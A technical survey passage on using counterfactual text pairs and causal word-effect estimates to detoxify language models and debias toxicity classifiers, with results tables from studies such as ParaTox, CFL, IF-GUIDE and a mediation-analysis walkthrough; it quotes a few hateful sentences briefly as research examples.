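The best-known pairs come from human editors. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to change texts as little as possible so that a different label applied. One task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With 8,300 training examples, a model trained on a mixture of originals and edits scored 67.1% on edited test examples, while a model trained only on originals scored 55.4%. On unedited test examples,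 the mixture did worse, scoring 73.5% against 77.8%. Training on 500,000 originals raised the score on edited examples to 64.3%, still below the mixture's score.

Editors told to flip a text's label may also change its content. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, quote a pair in which an editor turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport". In another pair, the editor replaced "immigrants" with "my brother" in a sentence calling them the opposite of hard work. Both edits keep the contempt but change its target. Such edits may be good for teaching a classifier what counts as hate speech, but they don't produce counterfactual pairs for toxicity, because they remove the mention of women and immigrants, whom a detoxified model should still be able to talk about.

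ParaDetox comes closer to what detoxification requires. Wang and colleagues describe it as pairing each toxic sentence with three non-toxic rewrites by people. The toxic sentences average only 12 words and a Detoxify score of 0.89, so most are short and openly abusive. An editor can often clean up such a sentence by deleting a swearword, but a sentence that expresses a stereotype is much harder to fix that way.

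### Substituting words

Human edits are expensive, and Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, use a dictionary of antonyms instead. They train a simple sentiment classifier and list the words it weights most heavily. Some of these words express sentiment and others merely occur alongside it. To separate the two, they remove a listed word from a review and search for a review with the opposite label that is nearly identical after one of its own listed words is removed. For example, "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" match with a similarity of 0.977. They count a word as a cause of the label if its best match has a similarity above 0.95. They then replace every such word with an antonym and flip the label.

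For example, the word "free" can mislead a classifier because it is common in bad reviews of electronic books. From "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", the method makes a positive review that keeps "free" but says the book sounded interesting. If every negative review containing "free" gets such a partner, the word becomes equally common in both classes and no longer helps the classifier tell them apart.

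The original classifier's accuracy dropped by 10 to 37% on reviews that people had edited, and augmentation raised it by 12 to 25 percentage points. But antonyms work better for sentiment than for toxicity, because replacing "stupid" with "smart" reverses the claim as well as the tone. Making the same criticism civilly usually requires a new phrase that isn't in a dictionary.

### Rewrites by language models

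A language model can do the rewriting. For ParaTox, Wang and colleagues took 6,514 seed sentences from ToxiGen and 14,200 from Implicit Hate, a collection of indirect hate speech, and had Vicuna-13B write two paraphrases of each. One prompt asked for a polite and completely non-toxic version, and the other asked for a toxic version for a study of offensive language. They chose Vicuna because two Llama models often refused to write the toxic version.

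Vicuna also refused sometimes. It gave a valid polite paraphrase every time, but a valid toxic one for only 88.4% of the ToxiGen sentences, compared with 99.57% for Implicit Hate. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to ToxiGen's more explicit content, so the missing pairs are probably not a random sample. Their filter removed blank, irrelevant or nonsensical output, but did not check that the two paraphrases made the same claim or that one was more toxic than the other. They acknowledge that the pairs may carry over Vicuna's biases and lack the variety of human rewrites.

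Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, show why such checks matter. They asked ChatGPT and two smaller models to flip the labels of sexist and hateful texts with small changes, and two of the researchers then relabelled 100 rewrites per model and dataset. ChatGPT failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism rewrites and 42% of the hate speech rewrites. The smaller models did worse. Flan-T5, for example, replaced "more" with "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which leaves a stereotype in place.

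ChatGPT's rewrites often changed a great deal of the text without changing its label. It changed about 12 words or word pieces per text for sexism and 15 for hate speech, where human editors changed 2 and 7. These are old models, and current ones presumably follow the instruction better, but a researcher can check this only by reading a sample of the pairs.

### Rewriting twice

Some side effects can be cancelled without being identified. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a method for doing this when measuring what a reward model responds to. Their rewriter, GPT-4o, corrects spelling even when the instructions forbid any other change. If we compare an original text with its rewrite, we therefore measure the effect of the intended change plus the effect of better spelling. They rewrite the rewrite back to the original attribute and compare the two rewrites instead:

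- single rewriting: reward(original) − reward(rewrite);
- double rewriting: reward(rewrite of the rewrite) − reward(rewrite).

Researchers tested double rewriting on an attribute that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review had a reward of −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, still had no typos, and also scored −5.6. Single rewriting compares the original with the first rewrite and gives the initial vowel an effect of −2.0, all of which comes from the typos, while double rewriting compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added more typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

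Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right average effect if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they add a separate amount to the reward without interacting with the attribute or anything else in the text.

They used the method for measurement, but it could also supply training pairs. We would rewrite a toxic comment as a civil one, rewrite that as a toxic one, and keep only the two rewrites. Any tidying that the rewriter does in both directions would then appear in both versions. ParaTox gets part of this benefit because both of its versions are paraphrases of a seed sentence. The weak point is the assumption that the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions. If it softens the claim when asked for civility and sharpens it when asked for abuse, the final pair will still differ in claim as well as tone. The method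 also assumes that an incidental change affects the scores of both versions equally, which can fail too. If a toxicity classifier misses a misspelled insult, correcting the spelling raises the abusive version's score but leaves the civil version's unchanged.

### Guessing what the writer meant

Even a skilful rewriter can produce an incomplete set of counterfactuals if it always chooses the most likely reading of a text. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) call such a rewriter a context-guessing machine, whether it is a human annotator or a model.

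In their example, a classifier should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of how the reviewer feels about the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write positively if they like the product and negatively if they don't. The tenth is sarcastic, and writes positively about a product they dislike and neutrally about one they like. Half of the reviewers like the product, so a positive review has a 90% chance of coming from a straightforward reviewer. The rewriter therefore treats every positive review as straightforward and writes a negative version. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the true counterfactual is a neutral review, which the rewriter never produces. Training on the original and rewritten reviews teaches the classifier to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but it may still treat neutral ones differently.

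The gap in this example closes if the training data contain neutral reviews, because only a sarcastic reviewer writes those, and rewriting them supplies the missing link to positive reviews. In general, the gap does not always close. Mouli and colleagues prove that the invariance learned from a rewriter that guesses the context is never stronger than true counterfactual invariance, and they give a linear model in which it is strictly weaker. To address this, they propose sampling several plausible contexts for each text and writing a counterfactual for each context.

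An online comment such as "Nice work, genius" may be friendly or contemptuous. If a rewriting model classifies a contemptuous one as friendly, it will leave the comment unchanged, and the corpus will contain no civil version of it.

### What classifiers learn from the pairs

In 2021, Sen and colleagues trained BERT to detect sexism and hate speech, either on original texts alone or on a corpus of the same size that combined originals with human-edited versions. A follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), measured how often such classifiers flag harmless texts that mention women, religions or other groups. It used HateCheck, a set of test sentences designed to be difficult, and tweets from other datasets.

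| Measure | Task | Originals only | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, same source as training data | Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| | Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Macro F1, new source | Sexism | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | Hate speech | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Harmless tweets flagged | Sexism | 16% | 37% |
| | Hate speech | 36% | 43% |
| Harmless HateCheck sentences flagged | Sexism | 32% | 49% |
| | Hate speech | 24% | 8% |

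Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Training on the pairs made the classifiers slightly worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data, as would be expected if it had removed some accidental correlations. In three of the four comparisons, it also made the classifiers more likely to treat harmless mentions of a group as toxic.

The edits probably explain much of the increase. In the sexism data, 79% of them changed a gender word, as in the sentence about commentators, and so intervened on the target of the comment. If "females" is the main difference between a sexist sentence and its harmless version, a classifier trained on both will learn to associate the word with sexism. But some of the increase may come from the sexism classifier flagging more tweets of every kind, since it also missed far fewer sexist ones (33%, down from 64%).

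The exception in the last row fits this explanation. Only 23% of the hate-speech edits changed an identity term, while 55% changed a word expressing emotion or judgment. The classifier trained on the original texts flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", and training on the edits made the classifier rely more on the attitude expressed than on the group mentioned. When Sen and colleagues trained separate classifiers on different types of edit, those trained only on edits to gender or identity words raised the most false alarms on HateCheck. For hate speech, training on a mixture of edit types reduced the false alarms without lowering F1.

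Results outside toxicity are even less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared training on edited and ordinary examples for natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. With datasets of similar size, models trained on the edited data generalised no better, and some were less robust on difficult examples.

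Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on linear regression. Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1, and that some features of a text really bear on it while others are spurious and only correlate with it. Ideally, an edit changes all the real features to values typical of the other label and leaves the spurious ones alone. Each spurious value then occurs equally often with each label, so the spurious features have zero covariance with the label and regression gives them no weight.

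If the editor changes only some of the real features, the unedited ones also occur once with each label, so regression discards them along with the spurious ones. In the simplest case, a model trained on edits that cover less than half of the real signal is worse than one trained without edits.

Joshi and He observed the same pattern in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. When they trained it on inference examples that editors had changed by inserting words, it scored 79% on test examples changed in the same way. On examples changed by negation, it scored 55%, compared with 69% for a model trained on ordinary data. If editors detoxify comments mainly by deleting swearwords, we should therefore expect a classifier trained on those edits to get better at detecting swearwords and possibly worse at detecting stereotypes. In Joshi and He's experiments, a wider range of edits improved accuracy on new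 data even when the training set stayed the same size.

Variety seems to help with toxicity as well. In the 2023 comparison of rewriters, Sen and colleagues got the best results on unfamiliar sexism from a mixture of human and automatic edits. On unfamiliar hate speech, however, human edits worked best, and ChatGPT's were nearly as good.

### Training generators on pairs

Preference training uses both halves of a pair. In direct preference optimisation, a widely used version, the model learns to raise the probability of the civil text y⁺ relative to the toxic text y⁻ by minimising

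−log σ( β × [ log p′(y⁺ | x)/p(y⁺ | x) − log p′(y⁻ | x)/p(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, p the original model, p′ the model in training, and β a constant that controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two texts. A feature that both texts share gives the model no reason to prefer one of them. Any consistent difference does, whether it is a difference in tone, in length or in the strength of the claim. A habit of the rewriter therefore works like the phrase "Yes, you are right" in the reward-model experiment. Wang and colleagues add that preference training changes many weights and may degrade unrelated abilities. Whether it removes the components that produce abuse or merely bypasses them is a question for mediation analysis.

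Another approach trains the model only on civil text. *UniDetox* (2025) first fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text. It then generates new text, favouring tokens that are more probable under the original model than under the toxic copy, and fine-tunes the model on the result. These texts are not rewrites of toxic originals, so their topics need not match those of the corpus. If fine-tuning on toxic text made the copy more likely to produce political content as well as abuse, the generated text will avoid both.

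In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues rewrite the toxic corpus itself. They prompt Qwen2.5-3B to reword a hateful text and, at every token, compare Qwen's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on hate speech. The method penalises the tokens that the smaller model favours most strongly relative to Qwen. The more the two models disagree, the more tokens it penalises and the heavier the penalty. It generates 18 candidates per text and keeps the one with the best average of non-toxicity, as scored by Detoxify, and similarity in meaning to the original.

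The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 640 of these rewrites and had them continue sentences from ToxiGen. They computed toxicity probability as Gehman and colleagues did, but with Detoxify scores.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of its output | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
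| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 → 0.20 | not reported | 49.4% → 46.4% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.20 | not reported | 47.2% → 44.2% |

These are large reductions. (The fall from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL in the abstract of *Detoxification for LLM* is measured from the score of the best earlier methods, not of the untouched model.) GPT2-XL's toxicity probability also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on prompts about disability, even though the training texts contained no abuse of this kind.

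The models lost only a little knowledge, but their writing became noticeably worse. Perplexity more than doubled for LLaMA2-7B and Falcon-7B, and the proportion of distinct word pairs in GPT2-XL's output fell from 0.43 to 0.22. With UniDetox, LLaMA2-7B had a higher toxicity probability, 0.28, but its output had a perplexity of only 7.0.

The table may make the elaborate decoding method look more important than it is. Rewrites made with the prompt alone barely helped GPT2-XL, leaving its toxicity probability at 0.48 in a simplified version of the experiment, but they reduced it to between 0.18 and 0.25 for the three larger models in the first four rows. On LLaMA2-7B, a standard decoding method that also contrasts two models did slightly better than the new one, with a toxicity probability of 0.15, lower perplexity and a higher MMLU score. The comparisons do not include fine-tuning on 640 ordinary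 civil texts, so we can't tell how much of the benefit depends on rewriting hateful ones. Detoxify was also used both to select the rewrites and to measure the outcome, which favours any wording whose toxicity it fails to detect.

Shao and colleagues argue that cleaning a pretraining corpus can fundamentally reduce the toxicity a model learns from it. Their experiment does not test this, because every model was trained on ordinary web text before it was trained on any rewrites. Experiments that vary the share of toxic text in pretraining address the question more directly.

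The five published example rewrites show how difficult it is to change only the tone. One replaces a slur for Jews with "Jews" but keeps the claim that they are in control, leaving a politely worded conspiracy theory. Another turns a complaint about foreigners into the statement that foreigners "just don't bother me". A threat to stab a Muslim family becomes a wish to "intervene harshly", with no mention that the family is Muslim. A remark about noisy black women loses the word "black". In the simplified experiment, the average similarity between originals and rewrites was 0.87, where 1 means identical, but a reversed claim or a missing group can easily go unnoticed in such an average.

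## Can the causal effect of single words guide detoxification?

Changing one word at a time takes much less work than rewriting whole comments. A researcher can measure how much each change lowers a toxicity score, then train a language model to avoid the words with the largest effects. In tests on two small, old models, this training reduced how often the models continued harmless prompts with toxic text, and the method put little penalty on the names of groups. The method works badly when the abuse comes from how words combine, and more recent methods score words in context instead of giving each one a fixed value.

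### From word effects to a sentence score

Madhavan and colleagues call their method Causally Fair Language (CFL). It works as follows:

1. Estimate each word's ATE as described earlier, using a masked language model such as BERT to propose replacements and a toxicity classifier to score the results.
2. Store the ATEs, one per word, in a table.
3. Score any other sentence by looking up its words and taking either the sum or the maximum of their values.
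4. Have the language model continue toxic prompts, about 25 times each, and fine-tune it to lower the scores of what it writes.

In the earlier example, "Gender1 people are stupid", the effect of "stupid" was 0.87 and that of "Gender1" was 0.04. If these were also the averages in the table and the other words had no effect, the sentence would score 0.91 by the sum and 0.87 by the maximum. "Gender1 people are smart" would score 0.04 by either rule. Training a language model on these scores would therefore strongly discourage it from using "stupid" but barely discourage it from mentioning the group.

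Both rules have flaws. With the sum, many slightly suspect words can add up to the same penalty as one insult, and words with negative values can offset an insult that is still in the text. With the maximum, a second insult adds no penalty if it is no worse than the first.

Madhavan and colleagues use three tables of word effects, for offensive, abusive and hateful language, each based on a version of HateBERT. Building the tables took 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and looking up words during training is much faster than running a classifier. The names of groups have small effects. The highest value across the three tables is 0.11 for "women", 0.07 for "Muslim", 0.05 for "Black" and −0.06 for "Hispanic".

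Madhavan and colleagues also checked whether the table depends on the model that fills the gaps. When they replaced RoBERTa with BERT, the values for only 2% of words changed by more than 0.2. This is reassuring for strong insults but not for the names of groups, because a change of 0.2 is larger than any of the values above.

### Results on OPT and GPT-2

The experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 350 million, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Madhavan and colleagues tested both on RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective as the scorer. The headline figures are for the prompt and continuation together, so a toxic prompt can make the whole text count as toxic whatever the model adds. They also report scores for the continuations alone, which are more informative. These are the results for OPT with the maximum rule:

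| Measure | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity, with prompt | 0.336 → 0.268 | 0.755 → 0.729 |
| At least one toxic text in 25, with prompt | 0.237 → 0.120 | 0.966 → 0.966 |
| Expected maximum toxicity, continuation only | 0.409 → 0.329 | 0.690 → 0.645 |
| At least one toxic continuation in 25 | 0.327 → 0.199 | 0.770 → 0.717 |
| Share of all continuations that are toxic | 0.035 → 0.015 | 0.138 → 0.103 |

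Toxic continuations became less than half as common after non-toxic prompts and about a quarter less common after toxic ones. For GPT-2 with the sum rule, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.269 to 0.191 after non-toxic prompts but rose from 0.749 to 0.757 after toxic ones.

Madhavan and colleagues conclude that CFL does significantly better than other methods on non-toxic prompts. However, they took the other methods' scores from earlier work, which used different subsets of the prompts, as they note themselves. Unmodified GPT-2 shows how much this matters. Its toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts is 0.179 in their table, but Gehman and colleagues had measured 0.48. It is fairer to compare each method with its own starting point:

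| Method | Toxicity probability of GPT-2, non-toxic prompts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Banning listed words | 0.48 → 0.43 | 10% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.48 → 0.39 | 19% |
| CFL, sum rule | 0.179 → 0.108 | 40% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.48 → 0.23 | 52% |
| PPLM | 0.48 → 0.17 | 65% |

Vocabulary shifting is the non-causal method most similar to CFL. It learns from labelled text how strongly each token is associated with toxicity, and raises the probability of non-toxic tokens during generation. CFL seems to do better, though the comparison is still rough. PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation, achieved the largest reduction in toxicity but took about 25 seconds per text, compared with 0.09 seconds for CFL.

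Madhavan and colleagues found that perplexity on ordinary web text rose during fine-tuning, and chose settings at which it had not risen much. To test for bias against mentions of groups, they used BOLD, a set of prompts about people of different genders, races and religions. They measured how much worse each detoxified model was than its original model at predicting sentences about protected groups. The gap was smaller for CFL than for models from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). But a method that changes a model less will usually produce a smaller gap, so we would need to compare models that had lost the same amount of toxicity.

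The published examples show another problem. One prompt, about the philosophical paradox of Buridan's ass (a donkey), stops at "ass". In all five continuations shown, the fine-tuned GPT-2 turns "ass" into a different word, such as "assimilation" or "assiduously". Another prompt stops at "butt", which becomes "buttress". Madhavan and colleagues present these as toxic prompts that the model made harmless, but neither prompt was abusive. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* warns that toxicity classifiers can mistakenly flag text cut off mid-word. If fine-tuning caused the change in the first example, it removed the subject of the sentence, the donkey.

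### Why the effect of a spurious word is at most 0.25

In their follow-up paper, Madhavan and Wadhawan prove that the ATE of a word that merely accompanies toxicity can't exceed 0.25. Their proof uses a simple classifier. Let a(w) be the share of sentences containing the word w that annotators labelled toxic. The score of a sentence is the highest a(w) among its words. They make two assumptions:

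- The replacement word has a lower a(w) than the most toxic word in the rest of the sentence.
- Whenever a sentence with the spurious word is toxic, the rest of the sentence contains a word at least as toxic.

Consider the toxic sentences first. By the second assumption, some other word sets the maximum. By the first, the replacement doesn't exceed it either, so the score stays the same and the effect is zero. In the non-toxic sentences, the spurious word may itself set the maximum, and replacing it can then lower the score by at most a, its own value. Since a share 1 − a of the sentences containing the word are non-toxic,

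ATE ≤ a × 0 + (1 − a) × a = a(1 − a) ≤ 1/4.

The last step holds because a(1 − a) is largest at a = 0.5. If "senate" appeared in every political comment in the earlier example and in no other comment, its a would be 0.73 and its ATE would be at most 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20.

The algebra is right, but the bound depends mostly on the second assumption. Suppose a share q of the toxic sentences contain no word more toxic than the spurious one. Replacing the spurious word can then lower the score by up to a in those sentences as well, and the bound rises to a(1 − a) + qa². For "senate" with q = 0.5, this is 0.46. A value of 0.5 is plausible, because in the six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, between 23% and 67% of abusive posts contained no word from a lexicon of abusive terms.

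A low ATE also does not prove that a word is harmless. A mild insult that always occurs with a worse one satisfies the second assumption, so its ATE is also at most 0.25. Madhavan and Wadhawan defend the maximum rule as a cautious choice for toxicity, since one toxic word is enough to make a sentence toxic. But for the same reason, the rule can hide the effect of every toxic word except the worst.

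They also computed ATEs with seven ordinary classifiers on each of two datasets, for the words "African", "Black", "female", "gay" and "Hispanic". All 70 values were below 0.25, and most were well below the classifier's original score for the word. These are some of the results on the dataset of Gao and Huang:

| Classifier | "Black": score → ATE | "gay": score → ATE | "African": score → ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
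| Logistic regression | 0.300 → 0.108 | 0.470 → 0.167 | 0.201 → 0.099 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.510 → 0.047 | 0.657 → 0.107 | 0.460 → 0.002 |
| Neural network, one layer | 0.000 → 0.059 | 1.000 → 0.197 | 0.000 → 0.003 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.000 → 0.097 | 0.993 → 0.165 | 0.000 → 0.160 |

The ATE was higher than the original score in 15 of the 30 comparisons with neural networks. Madhavan and Wadhawan suggest that these networks may have overfitted on the second dataset, which would explain why their scores are close to 0 or 1.

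Some of the reductions are also less impressive than they look, because they compare a score with an ATE, which is a difference between scores. On the second dataset, gradient boosting gave all five words a score of exactly 0.269, probably because it had learned nothing about them and was returning its default. The difference between two default scores is roughly zero, so the drop from 0.269 to 0.013 for "Black" is not evidence that the ATE removed a bias.

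### Classifiers and readers

A CFL table lists words' effects on a classifier's score, which may differ from their effects on readers. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) estimates a word's effect on the labels that people gave to comments, which is closer to its effect on readers. In the paper's causal graph, the writer's intent influences both the word and the rest of the text, so a classifier trained on such data can attribute the toxicity of the surrounding violent sentences to the word "kill".

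To correct this, they add a weighted average of the classifier's errors to its estimate of the effect. A comment containing "kill" gets a larger weight if the rest of it is peaceful than if it is full of violence, which breaks the link between the word and its usual surroundings. In one test with an artificial word whose true effect was 50 percentage points, the uncorrected estimate was off by 17 points and the corrected one by 1.5.

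Bansal and Sharma then applied the method to real words in Civil Comments, a large collection of comments with toxicity labels. The estimated effects, in percentage points, were 22.3 for "gay", 14.6 for "racist", 12.9 for "black", 9.9 for "white", 5.8 for "hate" and 0.1 for "guys". They read the figures for "gay" and "black" as signs of annotator bias, which adjusting for confounding does not remove. Some of the effect of "gay" may also come from its use as an insult. Whatever the cause, a generator trained against these values would avoid "gay" more than "racist" or "hate".

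Bansal and Sharma argue that a classifier should usually learn a word's estimated effect rather than be forced to ignore the word. For "kill", accuracy was 79.7% with the estimated effect and 78.9% with the effect set to zero. They allow an effect of zero where fairness requires it, but that is a decision about how the model should behave, which can't be derived from the data.

Wang and Culotta (2018), in *When do Words Matter?*, measured effects on readers directly by showing different people two versions of a sentence that differed in one word, and asking how desirable a neighbourhood seemed or whether the author was likely to be male. They compared the answers with estimates that four algorithms had made from existing text. The highest correlation was 0.75 for Yelp reviews, but only 0.34 for tweets and 0.11 for Airbnb listings. The effects also varied with the sentence. Replacing "boyfriend"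 with "buddy" changed the author's perceived gender more after "my" than after "your", and averaging the effect across sentences would hide this difference. The study didn't cover toxicity, but the same design would work for it.

### What replacing a word changes

The effect of "stupid" combines rudeness with a negative judgment, as we saw when "smart" replaced it. Following *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024), we would isolate the effect of rudeness on readers by comparing rude and civil texts in which everything else, including the claims, has the same distribution.

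In practice, a researcher has to summarise "everything else" in a set of numbers. If the summary leaves out the claim a comment makes, the estimate for rudeness absorbs part of the claim's effect. A more detailed summary reduces this error but can make the estimate depend on very few texts. For example, if only 1 in 100 comments making a certain claim is civil, that comment gets a weight of 100 to represent them all. Lin and colleagues bound the error from omitted features, but their bound depends on assumptions about how important those features are.

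Another weakness of letting a masked language model fill the gap is that it can underestimate the effect of a predictable word. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, studied a nearly identical way of measuring a word's importance to a classifier. In the phrase "stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so the "replacement" is almost always the same word and the measured effect is close to zero. The effect stayed close to zero even when they randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer. CFL avoids this extreme case by using alternatives to the original word, but a model may still replace one insult with another in a stock phrase, which would lead CFL to underestimate the effects of both.

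Deleting the word is simpler than replacing it, though it leaves an unnatural sentence. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that replacement works better than deletion. *CausalSent* (2025) avoids choosing a replacement by masking the word in texts that contain it and adding it to the front of texts that don't. However, the paper describes its test data as very artificial.

### Negation, quotation and argument

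Once the table is built, word order no longer affects a sentence's score. The maximum rule gives the same score to "you are stupid", "you are not stupid", and "calling her stupid was cruel". Training a language model on these scores therefore penalizes it for reporting or condemning an insult as well as for using one. Averaging over contexts makes the table less sensitive to odd individual sentences, but it also discards the information needed to tell these cases apart.

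The opposite mistake is to miss abuse that contains no abusive words. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, built 4,745 such texts by working backwards from a hostile conclusion to premises that sound reasonable. For example, the premises might be that groups that increase crime harm the community and that a particular group increases crime in the town, which leaves the reader to conclude that the group should be expelled. Dedicated hate-speech detectors, general language models and safety models all did worse on these texts than on openly hateful ones. Supplying the missing steps of the argument improved detection. Replacing single words is unlikely to reveal such an argument, and a word table built with one of these detectors would have the same weakness.

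Madhavan and colleagues concede several of these points, acknowledging that annotators often disagree about hate, that automatic scores may not match human judgments, and that the table has no values for words missing from its source data. They also note that a harmless continuation is often impossible if the toxic word comes early in the prompt. They argue that the table is fast, that anyone can inspect it, and that it reduces bias against groups, though they don't claim it eliminates that bias.

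### Scoring tokens in context

Later methods still work with single tokens but let the same word have different values in different places. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) scores each token in the training data by its influence, an estimate of how much more likely toxic completions would become if that token had more weight in training. It subtracts the token's influence on non-toxic completions so that common words such as "the" don't score highly. It then selects up to 2% of the tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones, because toxicity is rarely confined to one token. Training then rewards the model for predicting the other tokens and penalises it for predicting the selected ones.

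They trained Llama-3.2-1B from scratch on a billion tokens of web text and measured toxicity with Detoxify on RealToxicityPrompts. LAMBADA, in the last column, tests whether a model can predict the final word of a passage.

| Training | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.593 | 17.8 | 50.7% |
| Texts with banned words removed | 0.422 | 17.8 | 49.8% |
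| Texts that Detoxify rates toxic removed | 0.350 | 17.7 | 49.5% |
| Selected tokens penalised | 0.085 | 23.0 | 44.5% |

The penalty removed far more toxicity than either filter, but it clearly reduced capability. The loss of capability was much smaller when Coalson and colleagues used the penalty to fine-tune existing models. Toxicity probability fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. The method also reduced implicit toxicity. For Pythia-1B, another small model, the toxicity probability according to a classifier trained on implicit hate fell from 0.563 to 0.230 with the penalty, and to 0.455 after removing texts with banned words.

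*FORGE* (2026) looks for the token responsible for toxicity while the model is writing. Once the text becomes toxic, it removes each of the last few tokens in turn and rescores the text. It then looks for the most probable non-toxic alternative to the token whose removal lowers toxicity most. This estimates the treatment effect of one word in one sentence, rather than an average across contexts.

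A word in the prompt can also make a model's output toxic without being toxic itself. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) masks words in a prompt and counts how many of 100 outputs are toxic. OLMo, an open language model, produced 26 toxic outputs from a prompt about a cute little girl and her piglet. Masking "piglet" reduced the number to 1, and masking "and" reduced it to 4. A CFL table would probably give both words values near zero, because it records how a word affects the toxicity of its own sentence, not of the text a model writes next.

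## What does causal mediation analysis show about where toxicity is produced?

Masking the word "piglet" in a prompt made OLMo's outputs much less toxic, but this didn't show which parts of the model produced the toxic output in response to that word. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen mediator, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer. Researchers have found components whose removal reduces toxicity more than removing random ones does. But toxicity is usually spread too widely for a few components to account for it, and knowing where a model handles toxic language has not reliably helped researchers choose where to intervene.

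### Total, direct and indirect effects

A drug may act on a disease and also cause headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The part of the drug's effect on the disease that comes through the aspirin is its indirect effect, and the rest is its direct effect.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, put a component of a language model in the place of the aspirin. They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The change in the ratio is the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man". To find out how much of it passes through one component, they do the following:

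1. Run the model on both prompts and save the component's activation from each run.
2. Run the "nurse" prompt again, but overwrite the component with its activation from the "man" run. The change from the ordinary "nurse" run is the indirect effect.
3. Run the "man" prompt again, but hold the component at its activation from the "nurse" run. The change from the ordinary "nurse" run is the direct effect.

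Researchers call this copying of activations between runs activation patching. Write x and x′ for the two prompts, M(x) for the component's activation on x, and Y(x, m) for the output when the model reads x with the component set to m. Then

- total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x));
- indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x));
- direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x)).

(Vig and colleagues divide each difference by the original output, so their total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.)

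In a hypothetical test for toxicity, a model continues an abusive prompt and a civil prompt that makes the same point. We record the probability of a toxic continuation when the outputs of a set of attention heads are taken from either run.

| Prompt | Activations of the heads | Probability of a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | From the civil run | 0.10 |
| Civil | From the abusive run | 0.35 |
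| Abusive | From the civil run | 0.20 |
| Abusive | From the abusive run | 0.50 |

The total effect is 0.40, of which 0.25 passes through the heads and 0.10 goes around them. The remaining 0.05 is an interaction, because the heads have more influence when the rest of the model is also processing the abusive prompt. Giving the heads their civil activations therefore lowers the probability by 0.30 on the abusive prompt, while giving them their abusive activations raises it by only 0.25 on the civil one. The 0.30 figure is more useful for detoxification, which starts from the abusive case.

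The size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, depends on the scale used to measure the outcomes. In log-odds, the same four outcomes give a total effect of 2.20, an indirect effect of 1.58 and a direct effect of 0.81, so the interaction becomes −0.19.

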